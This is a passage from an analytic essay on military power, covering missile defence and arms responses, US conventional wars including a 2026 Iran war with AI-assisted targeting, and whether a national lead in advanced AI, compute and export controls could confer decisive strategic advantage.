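| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | It flies low and can take long detours around radars | It adds little if ordinary missiles can get through | Prestige and the interests of its designers |
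| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | It stays under water, where no missile interceptor can reach it | It too adds little unless missiles might fail | Soviet designers wanted a giant nuclear torpedo around 1950, before missile defences existed |

The evidence that American missile defence prompted new Russian weapons is strongest for Avangard, Burevestnik and Poseidon. Russia would almost certainly have built something like Sarmat anyway, though perhaps with fewer decoys. None of these weapons was urgent. When Avangard entered service in December 2019, seventeen years after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States had only 44 long-range interceptors, which Russia's older missiles could easily overwhelm.

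China had more to fear because its force was smaller. According to a 2019 Pentagon report quoted by the American Physical Society, China justified manoeuvring warheads, multiple warheads, decoys and jamming as necessary to counter missile defences. That same year James Miller, a former Pentagon official, warned that plans for hundreds of extra interceptors on ships would lead to substantial growth in China's arsenal. Satellite images of the new silos appeared two years later, but by Zhang's account China had decided on the size of its force in 2015 and 2016, before Miller's warning. Fear of American defences was one cause of that decision, along with fear of an American first strike, so it is impossible to say how many of the silos are due to defences alone.

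In the summer of 2021 China reportedly tested a weapon that entered orbit before releasing a glider. Such a weapon can approach from any direction, including over the South Pole, where American radars are sparse. The Soviet Union had earlier deployed an orbital nuclear missile, from 1968 to 1983, largely to get around American radars that faced north. *A Missile Defense Review for the United States* (Peters, 2025) cites Russian and Chinese interest in orbital weapons as a reason for broader American defences. China and Russia justify these weapons by pointing to American defences, and the weapons are now used to argue for more defences, as the security dilemma would predict.

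Russia and China also defended the ABM Treaty in a joint statement in 2000, and in May 2025 they jointly condemned the American plan as deeply destabilising. Such statements are easy to make, and the two governments would probably have issued them whatever the details of the plan. The construction of silos and the testing of new weapons are much better evidence of what they fear.

### The case for a limited defence

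A small defence has more plausible uses than a complete one. It might stop a missile launched by accident or by a rogue officer, or prevent a weak state from threatening the United States with a handful of missiles. An opponent that could otherwise fire one missile as a warning would have to fire many to be confident that any would arrive, which is much riskier. At a 55 per cent hit rate, four interceptors would probably stop a single warhead without decoys, and an American president might then be less willing to give in to North Korean threats. CSIS has argued that critics, as well as Trump, have made questionable assumptions about the ground-based system's reliability, and that it would be more useful to debate how to improve it.

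Such a defence may soon be impossible even against North Korea. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate that the country may soon be able to launch 20 ICBMs with several warheads each. Even with only two warheads per missile, there would be 40 warheads and barely one existing interceptor for each.

A limited defence also has to avoid alarming China, and some of its supporters make this difficult. According to Lamb and Grego, these supporters want it to stop attacks that include "a ragged retaliation", the weakened response of a country that has already suffered a first strike. A Chinese planner would take this aim as confirmation that the shield is part of an offensive strategy.

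Basing interceptors far from a rival's missiles could make a defence less threatening. The American Physical Society discusses drones that would carry interceptors off the coast of North Korea, too far from Russian and Chinese missile fields to threaten those countries' current ICBMs. In Jervis's account, visibly defensive weapons of this kind ease the security dilemma. But the drones would be too slow to protect the United States from North Korea's new solid-fuelled missile, and orbital interceptors numerous enough to do so would also pass over China. The society adds that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals start responding to it at once.

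### Whether AI or cheap launch could reverse the cost ratio

The physicists' cost assumptions come from a 2012 study, and launching satellites has become far cheaper since then. Albon (2025), in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, reports a CBO finding that cheaper launches could cut older cost estimates for an orbital layer by up to 40 per cent. But in CBO's latest estimate, launch already accounts for less than 5 per cent of the cost, so even free launches would leave the ratio almost unchanged.

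Cheaper satellites would matter more. CBO assumes $22 million for each interceptor satellite. SpaceX planned to spend about $3 million per tonne on its Starlink communications satellites, including launch, while the physicists' estimate assumes at least $32 million. Their system of 5,500 interceptors against ten liquid-fuelled missiles would weigh about 3,300 tonnes, so at Starlink's price it would cost about $10 billion. Replacing it every five years would make the 20-year cost $40 billion, or $4 billion for each of the ten missiles. That is 20 times the assumed $200 million cost of an additional ICBM, instead of 370 times.

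AI might close the remaining gap by automating design and manufacturing. It might also help to distinguish warheads from decoys or to work out a missile's course sooner. Working out the course sooner could remove the 30-second delay that raises the number of interceptors needed from 4,000 to 5,500, but only by leaving a person almost no time to decide whether to fire. On these assumptions, the cost ratio could plausibly reverse.

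It is much less likely against Russia or China, whose mobile missiles use solid fuel. Stopping ten missiles like North Korea's solid-fuelled one, with 30 seconds to decide, would take 36,000 interceptors. Even at Starlink's price, the cost ratio would be about 130 to one. That price is probably an underestimate, because interceptors need powerful engines, precise sensors and very high reliability, unlike communications satellites.

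A rich state might not need to pass Nitze's test, because it could outspend its rival and build a shield large enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. This is roughly pimpale's scenario, which relies on about 100,000 orbital interceptors. By CBO's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, that many interceptors could attack about 128 missiles at once. Replacing a fifth of them each year would cost $440 billion at today's estimated price. If AI made the satellites ten times cheaper, it would cost $44 billion, which the United States could afford.

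The shield would then have to work before rivals could respond to it. A rival would need about 130 more surviving missiles to exceed its capacity, and China has built more than twice that many silos since 2020. Stein and colleagues also think Russia and China could easily obtain effective countermeasures. If AI made satellites ten times cheaper for one country while its rivals' missiles and decoys stayed at the old price, the shield might stay ahead for a time. If rivals had similar AI, their costs would fall too.

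## Conventional superiority against Iraq, Iran and North Korea

The United States needs neither a disarming strike nor a missile shield against a country without nuclear weapons. Its wars with Iraq and Iran, and the war it avoided with North Korea, are the best evidence of how much it can impose on an opponent through conventional superiority.

### Command of the commons

*Command of the Commons* (Posen, 2003) attributes the United States' ability to fight far from home to its command of the commons, which are the sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet (4.6 kilometres). Countries own the airspace above them, but few can keep American aircraft out of it at that height. Command means that the United States gets far more military use out of the commons than anyone else, can credibly threaten to shut others out, and would win a fight over them so decisively that the loser could not try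 again for a very long time. Other states can still use the commons in peacetime.

The American position rests on equipment that few other countries can afford. In 2003 the United States had 54 nuclear-powered attack submarines, at more than $1 billion each, and only four other countries could build them. The United States also had bases around the world. Nineteenth-century Britain commanded the sea too, but it could strike quickly only within range of its ships' guns. American satellites can find targets deep inland, and American aircraft can hit them.

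The American advantage shrinks closer to an opponent's territory. Posen calls the air below 15,000 feet, the waters within several hundred kilometres of a hostile shore, and the land a "contested zone". Local forces usually care more about the outcome than the Americans do. They know the ground, have plenty of young men and can buy cheap weapons. In one raid in 2003, Iraqi anti-aircraft guns damaged 27 of 35 American attack helicopters. In 1988, a $1,500 Iranian mine of First World War design nearly sank the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*. In 2003, American, British and Australian mine hunters took almost a week to clear eleven mines from the approach to one Iraqi port.

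Fighting in cities is even harder. Posen cites a military rule of thumb that an infantry company needs a day to take one well-defended city block and loses 30 to 40 per cent of its soldiers doing it. After two such fights, the company would need months to recover. The US Army had about 180 infantry companies, so it could have taken about 360 of the thousands of blocks in a large capital before it ran out of fresh companies.

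Posen expected the United States to keep winning in contested zones, but with losses. He concluded that it could defend allies and stop regional aggressors, but could not sustain a policy of removing every threat by force.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The following January, an American-led coalition began more than five weeks of bombing, then retook Kuwait in a 100-hour ground campaign but left Saddam Hussein in power. The United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and sent inspectors, whom Saddam obstructed.

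For the next twelve years, the United States and its allies patrolled Iraqi airspace and enforced an embargo. Posen credits the embargo with starving Iraq's army and air force, so that Iraqi weapons were on the whole no better in 2003 than in 1991. American troops invaded in March 2003 and took Baghdad in three weeks.

Governing Iraq was much harder. Past operations to keep order have needed 2 to 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants, according to a study that Posen cites. For Iraq's 22 million people, that meant 44,000 to 440,000. By late May the occupiers had nearly 160,000 troops there, or about 7 per 1,000, and a senior British general already thought this too few. An insurgency and a civil war followed. About 4,500 American troops died before the United States withdrew in 2011, and several of the governments that emerged had close ties to Iran, America's main opponent in the region.

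Iraq is therefore the clearest case of the United States imposing its will on another state over a vital matter, the survival of that state's government. The United States had much less control over what happened in Iraq afterward.

### Why the United States did not attack North Korea

In 2002, President George W. Bush called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil". Iraq and North Korea were both far weaker than the United States. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme, but negotiated with North Korea, which had just expelled inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

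North Korea's nuclear arsenal, now about 50 warheads by most estimates, may not fully explain why the United States has held back from attacking it. The United States also held back in 1994, when President Clinton's government considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon that produced North Korea's plutonium. In 2003 American intelligence thought North Korea might have one or two untested bombs. North Korea first tested a bomb in October 2006.

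The 1994 decision suggests that North Korea's conventional artillery deterred an American attack through the threat of punishment. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, and roughly half of South Korea's people live in and around it. North Korea keeps thousands of guns and rocket launchers near the border, many of them in tunnels. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* that commanders told Clinton in May 1994 to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first ninety days of a war, as well as enormous civilian losses. Only the longest-range guns can reach central Seoul, and allied forces would destroy many of them within days, but they could not prevent the first salvoes.

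China's protection is another possible explanation. China fought the United States in Korea in 1950, and a 1961 treaty commits it to help North Korea if anyone attacks. In 2017 *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, argued that China should stay neutral if North Korea struck first but should intervene if the United States tried to overthrow its government. Iraq had no such protector. In November 1990 the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, voted for the UN resolution that authorised force against Iraq, and China abstained.

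| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The United States has not attacked since the 2006 test, even in the crisis of 2017 | It also held back in 1994 and 2003 |
| Artillery near Seoul | The expected casualties weighed heavily in 1994 | Iraq and Iran could also hit allied cities, and the United States attacked them |
| Chinese protection | China fought in 1950 and still has a defence treaty | China might not have gone to war over a strike on one reactor |
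| Weaker American motives | Iraq lies among the world's main oil exporters | North Korea's nuclear programme was much further advanced |

Chinese protection is a better explanation for why nobody invaded North Korea than for why nobody bombed its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. North Korea's artillery explains both, but only because the country had so much of it within range of Seoul's large population. The Iraqi missiles that hit Tel Aviv and Riyadh in 1991 killed far fewer people than a bombardment of Seoul could.

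These explanations probably apply in sequence. Artillery and China protected North Korea while it built nuclear weapons, and the weapons then let it threaten Japan and eventually the United States. Since 2006 all three have been present, so nobody can measure how much each contributes to deterrence. But the years before 2006 show that a state can sometimes deter the United States without a nuclear arsenal.

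### The war on Iran and the speed of targeting

Iran tested that possibility. It had no nuclear weapons and no ally committed to fight for it, but its missiles could reach the capitals of several US allies and it could close the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The United States and Israel attacked anyway on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

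Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by an American air force officer, puts the American total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Much of the targeting ran through the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir built on the drone-video project of 2017. It combines information from hundreds of intelligence sources, then suggests and ranks targets. Anthropic's Claude model provided what the Washington Institute calls an additional reasoning layer. More than 100,000 personnel use the system, according to Harper (2026).

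Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said that warnings now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. The 1,000-target figure is weaker evidence of what AI can do. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) traces the claim to the Washington Post, which credited AI only in part. The United States had also spent weeks on its largest build-up in the region since 2003, so planners had time to prepare target lists before the first day.

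### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, the United States hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The cause of the school strike is disputed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. President Trump had at first blamed Iran. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David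 Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts are compatible, since a system can recommend a target from old data and a person can approve it without looking further. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress called for the review's release in July. The Pentagon had still not published it in late November, so nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much each cause contributed.

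Speed does not fully explain the failure to check. Checking 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each would take about 42 eight-hour shifts, and even two hours per target would take only 250, although striking that many in a day, or one every 86 seconds, sounds too fast for human review. Analysts who know southern Iran are scarcer than Maven users, but a military of this size could have found them if it had made checking a priority. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the greatest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision.

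There is also little evidence that AI targeting spares civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the first American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced harm.

### Iran's answer

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states, and it blocked the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil passed through the strait each day, a fifth of the world's consumption. This caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record, followed by higher inflation and slower growth in much of the world. The Pentagon said it had spent $48.3 billion on the war by November. The Republicans lost control of Congress in that month's elections, and both Trump and his vice president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed.

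After a ceasefire in April, the United States imposed a naval blockade on Iran. A preliminary peace deal in June collapsed on 8 July, when Iran resumed attacks on ships. A few days later, Shuker and Milburn (2026) wrote in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". That overstated Iran's position, because the United States has since renewed its blockade and Iran has not obtained its terms. But later events seem to support their main point, that a much weaker state had kept the initiative. At the end of August, AP's *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) reported no way out in sight, although Trump had repeatedly declared victory.

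The American blockade had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels by 4 December, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The American military also said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, or about 27 a day if that means since July. Before the war, more than 100 ships a day used the strait, counting both directions. Iran was still attacking tankers, and American forces had destroyed two of its mine-laying drones within a week.

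Posen argued that time usually favours the United States, because command of the sea lets it isolate an opponent and wait. In this war each side has been able to isolate the other. The United States can stop Iran's trade, but Iran can disrupt the trade of America's Gulf allies from inside its own contested zone, which raises oil prices for all buyers. Posen also thought it plausible that Iran would master air, sea and land defence within a decade. He was right about the sea, but Iran's air defences could not stop thousands of strikes.

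Neither Russia nor China joined the fighting. Russia's 2025 partnership treaty with Iran contains no promise of mutual defence. China has helped mainly by buying Iran's oil, taking about nine tenths of its exports before the war. Both countries also supplied weapons over several decades, including Soviet-designed submarines and Chinese anti-ship missiles. The Chinese firm Jing'an tracked American warships, which could be useful to Iran, but it used public data, so its tracking is poor evidence that the Chinese state helped. Iran fought largely with what it already had and with allied militias in Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen.

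### Targets destroyed and aims achieved

Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, lists destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities and permanently ending its chances of getting a nuclear weapon among Trump's first objectives. American officials also spoke of a change of government, and reopening the strait became an aim after Iran closed it.

| Aim | Position in early December 2026 |
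|---|---|
| Change the government | Khamenei is dead, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him and the Islamic Republic survives |
| Destroy Iran's missile forces | Cooper says the war badly weakened them, but Iran still attacks American forces and ships |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Iran is not known to have one, but it has kept its enriched uranium |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Some ships pass under American escort; Iran calls its seven conditions for reopening it non-negotiable |

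Cooper said that the United States had met its military objectives in less than forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. He may be right by that narrower standard. But in November Iran again ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad, and officials still disagreed about how badly the attacks had damaged its nuclear sites, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judged the same month that attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities or make it bargain them away had not succeeded.

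By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran's government had still not given in. Maven could find more targets only if there were more worth hitting. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". AI shortened the time between noticing a target and hitting it, but did much less to change how much Iran's leaders were willing to endure. They had reason to endure a great deal once the attackers had killed one supreme leader and spoken of changing the government.

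The United States could try to settle the matter by invading Iran. Iran has about 90 million people, so Posen's range implies an occupation force of 180,000 to 1.8 million. The upper figure is larger than the American active-duty military.

### China's defences against American intervention

China has built a much larger contested zone. In 1996, when it fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups there, and China could do little about it. China then invested in weapons that would make such a deployment dangerous, including quiet submarines, long-range air defences, bombers with anti-ship missiles, and ballistic missiles designed to hit ships.

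The DF-21D missile has a range of about 1,500 kilometres, and the DF-26 can reach about 4,000, far enough to hit the American base on Guam. American carrier fighters can strike targets roughly 1,100 kilometres away and return without refuelling. If a carrier stays out of the DF-21D's range, its fighters therefore need tankers to reach the Chinese coast, and the carrier is still within range of the DF-26. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 1,800 ballistic missiles in these two range classes, although many cannot hit ships.

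Hitting a moving ship with a ballistic missile is harder than hitting a base. A carrier travels at about 55 kilometres per hour, so 15 minutes after a satellite last saw it, it could be anywhere in an area of about 600 square kilometres. The missile needs either updates on the ship's position or a sensor good enough to find the ship by itself, and American forces would try to jam both. No country has yet sunk a warship with an anti-ship ballistic missile. In 2023 the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, became the first to fire these missiles in combat. They hit merchant ships but no American warship.

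The think tank CSIS simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for a 2023 report, *The First Battle of the Next War*. The invasion failed in most versions, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships, typically including two American carriers, and hundreds of aircraft. War games depend on their designers' assumptions about weapons that nobody has used in a major war. Still, the result fits Posen's theory as applied to both sides. China can make the western Pacific very dangerous for American ships, and Taiwan, Japan and the United States can do the same to a Chinese fleet crossing the strait.

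### What cheap drones changed in Ukraine

The war that began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 became the first in which both sides used drones by the million. Many are small quadcopters that cost about $500 and carry an explosive, and a pilot steers them by video. Both armies use drones to watch and attack almost anything that moves within about 15 kilometres of the front, so neither can easily gather tanks for a breakthrough. In 2024 Russia captured about 4,000 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, and Western estimates put its dead and wounded in the hundreds of thousands. Drones slowed its advance, but so did mines, trenches and artillery.

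At sea, drones helped the weaker side. Ukraine had almost no warships left, but its explosive drone boats and missiles sank or damaged about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and pushed the rest away from Ukrainian ports.

By Jervis's cost test, long-range drones look better for the attacker when the defender relies on expensive interceptors. A Shahed drone, an Iranian design that Russia also builds, costs about $35,000, and a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so the defender spends more than $100 for every dollar the attacker spends. But Ukraine has also developed small interceptor drones. If one costs $3,000 and hits half the time, stopping a Shahed takes two on average, or $6,000, which is 17 cents for every dollar the attacker spends. The advantage can therefore shift within a few years, once one side develops a cheaper countermeasure.

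Surprise can matter more than the price of weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and, by American estimates, destroyed about ten aircraft, including bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. The attack did not affect Russia's missile silos or submarines.

On this evidence, drones make it cheaper to damage an enemy and stop its forces from moving, but they do not hold towns or govern people. They therefore help states resist conquest more than they help a state rule others. Drones with more autonomy could weaken this conclusion if they could police a city, but none did so in Ukraine.

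### Power over states without nuclear weapons

Conventional superiority still matters. Only nine of the 193 members of the United Nations have nuclear weapons. A state that could dictate to the other 184 would be more powerful than any empire in history, even if it never dominated Russia or China. The United States quickly overthrew the governments of Grenada, Panama and Iraq, and it reversed Iraq's conquest of Kuwait.

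Wars also give a biased sample of American power, because a government that expects to lose will often give way without a fight, and such cases attract less attention. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq. Years of sanctions and secret talks had already pushed it in that direction, but the timing suggests that fear of attack helped. The United States therefore has more influence over weaker states than its record in Iraq and Iran implies.

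Conventional superiority is still some way short of control. Many of the 184 countries are American allies that cooperate partly because they want protection, and they often refuse American requests. Others can do what Iran did and make the losses from coercing them outweigh the gains.

Using conventional superiority also gives other governments a reason to seek nuclear weapons. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up Libya's nuclear weapons programme. North Korea's state news agency cited his fate and Saddam Hussein's in 2016 to justify its own nuclear tests. North Korea would probably have tested anyway, but the argument is reasonable. Kreps and colleagues summarise Fearon as arguing that even a huge conventional lead, built with advanced AI, would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. Nuclear weapons therefore become more valuable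 to other states as such a lead grows.

A government considering a bomb must weigh the protection it would eventually provide against the risk of being attacked while building it. Suppose the government sees a 2 per cent chance of attack each year if it stays without nuclear weapons, or 33 per cent over twenty years. Building an arsenal would take five years, with an 8 per cent chance of a preventive attack in each, and would then make it safe. The total risk of building is 34 per cent, so the government gains nothing by trying. If it sees another non-nuclear state attacked and raises its estimate of its own yearly risk to 4 per cent, its twenty-year risk without weapons becomes 56 per cent, well above the risk of building them.

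The war on Iran could push such a calculation either way, because Iran's nuclear programme was one of the reasons for the attack. If other governments now expect a 15 per cent yearly chance of attack while they build, the total risk of building is also 56 per cent and the advantage disappears. The choice then depends largely on whether a state can protect itself during those five years. North Korea had its artillery and China to protect it. Iran had missiles, militias and the Strait of Hormuz, which have made the war very costly for the United States but did not prevent it.

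## A national lead in advanced AI

American superiority in conventional weapons does not let the United States dominate states that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Some AI researchers and company leaders think that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence could outpace every rival in science, weapons and production, and then impose its will on all of them, including those with nuclear weapons. AGI would match people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence would far exceed them at nearly all of it.

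### How a few months could become decisive

Bostrom set out the original argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term. He compared the leading project's head start with the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that change took days or weeks, the leader would probably complete it before anyone else began, but if it took decades, several projects would advance side by side.

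Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research, after which a lead of only months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly better ones. He argued that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and collects later versions of it. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, likened a country with the only superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

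By late 2026 the debate had turned to how long the opportunity would last. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and many American supporters of strict technology controls believe that AI may be only months from building its own successors. They think the United States has until then to exploit its larger supply of computing power.

Dominance by this route requires five things to happen in order. AI must speed up AI research, the leader's better models must speed up weapons research, factories must produce the weapons, the armed forces must put them into service, and the leader must use them before its rivals can respond.

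According to a TechCrunch report that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic once told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds of training. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google was three points behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic took first place alone in November. The leading companies are still overtaking one another, which counts against the forecast, although the later rounds it refers to have barely begun.

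### Whether AI speeds up AI research

AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, though nobody knows precisely by how much. The evaluator METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

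Tests of public models show rapid progress too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The set of tasks has changed, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

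Models are weaker at work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Research depends on this kind of judgement, because somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. If models don't improve at it, the need for human judgement will continue to limit the pace of research.

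If AI makes research twice as fast, a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the old pace. If it makes research ten times as fast, the same lead is worth two and a half years. A short lead could therefore become a large advantage. But a rival that can follow the same path still reaches the same point three months later, so the leader has no more time to use its advantage.

The lead also grows in calendar time if the rival works more slowly. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research. More compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If a rival with a ninth of the compute starts three months behind and works at a third of the leader's pace, research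 that takes the leader six months takes the rival eighteen, and the lead grows to fifteen months. The one-third is a guess, since some experiments must wait for the results of others, however many chips are available.

Parrack also considers the objection that China might be able to pool its compute while the United States can't. If five American companies split a nine-to-one compute advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project.

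### How large the American lead is

Most measurements compare closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between them is a rough guide to the US lead over China.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a public closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October, compared scores and put the Chinese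 model GLM-5.3 about six to seven months behind closed models, though some of those scores come from only a few tests. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang put the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts.

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a lead of 93 days lets the leader's models complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. If the best public model can handle tasks of 27 hours, a model 93 days behind can handle tasks of about 15 hours. That advantage is useful but much smaller than the one the conquistadors had over the Aztecs.

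The American lead also shows no sign yet of widening rapidly. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Three Chinese releases are too few to establish a trend, and companies choose when to publish. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true American lead could be longer than the public one, especially if companies hold back their strongest systems.

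### Copying, theft and open models

A follower can save time because it knows what works. It can read published research, hire people who have worked for the leader, or train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

A spy could steal the model itself. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. At one byte each, they would fit on a single large hard drive. When Soviet spies stole a bomb design in the 1940s, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants. Someone who steals a model has the finished product. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model at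 scale, so theft closes a software gap much faster than a compute gap.

Open-weight models make theft unnecessary for everything except the newest capabilities. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that giving away the K3 model could spread it far beyond Moonshot's computers and help the company compete with closed American systems. This approach is particularly attractive to a company short of chips, because users supply their own, but it also makes the model available to everyone else. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, in a controlled test by Epoch. A country can therefore acquire serious capabilities without leading in AI.

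### Export controls

Compute is harder to copy. The United States restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and of the machines that make them. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of a leading Nvidia chip. Huawei will therefore produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia that year, and Somala and Bye expect it to remain about four years behind until 2030.

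Finished data centres show a similar gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting foreign ones. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade publication citing the South China Morning Post, put their rented foreign compute at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's output this year is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s, with its best chip doing roughly half the work of one. The 2027 forecast may now be too high because in November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres.

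Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030 under different policies.

| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **United States sells China access to its compute** | 5 times | 3 times |
| **United States enforces strict controls** | 17 times | 5 times |

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that strict controls backfire by pushing China to make its own chips. In either column of the table, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But if the controls themselves caused China's production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the American advantage would be fivefold under both policies. The controls would then gain nothing in compute and would cost American companies their Chinese sales. Whether they work depends on how much they change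 China's behaviour. China was already seeking self-sufficiency in chips before the main controls began in 2022, so they are unlikely to be the only cause of its effort.

### From a better model to a weapon in service

AI greatly speeds up some kinds of research. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in their Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, describe an AI project that identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds. At the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year, that would have taken 160 years. They expect the greatest gains where answers are cheap to check. A team of six mathematicians might cost a million dollars a year and produce one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI can generate and test a thousand methods for a few hundred dollars.

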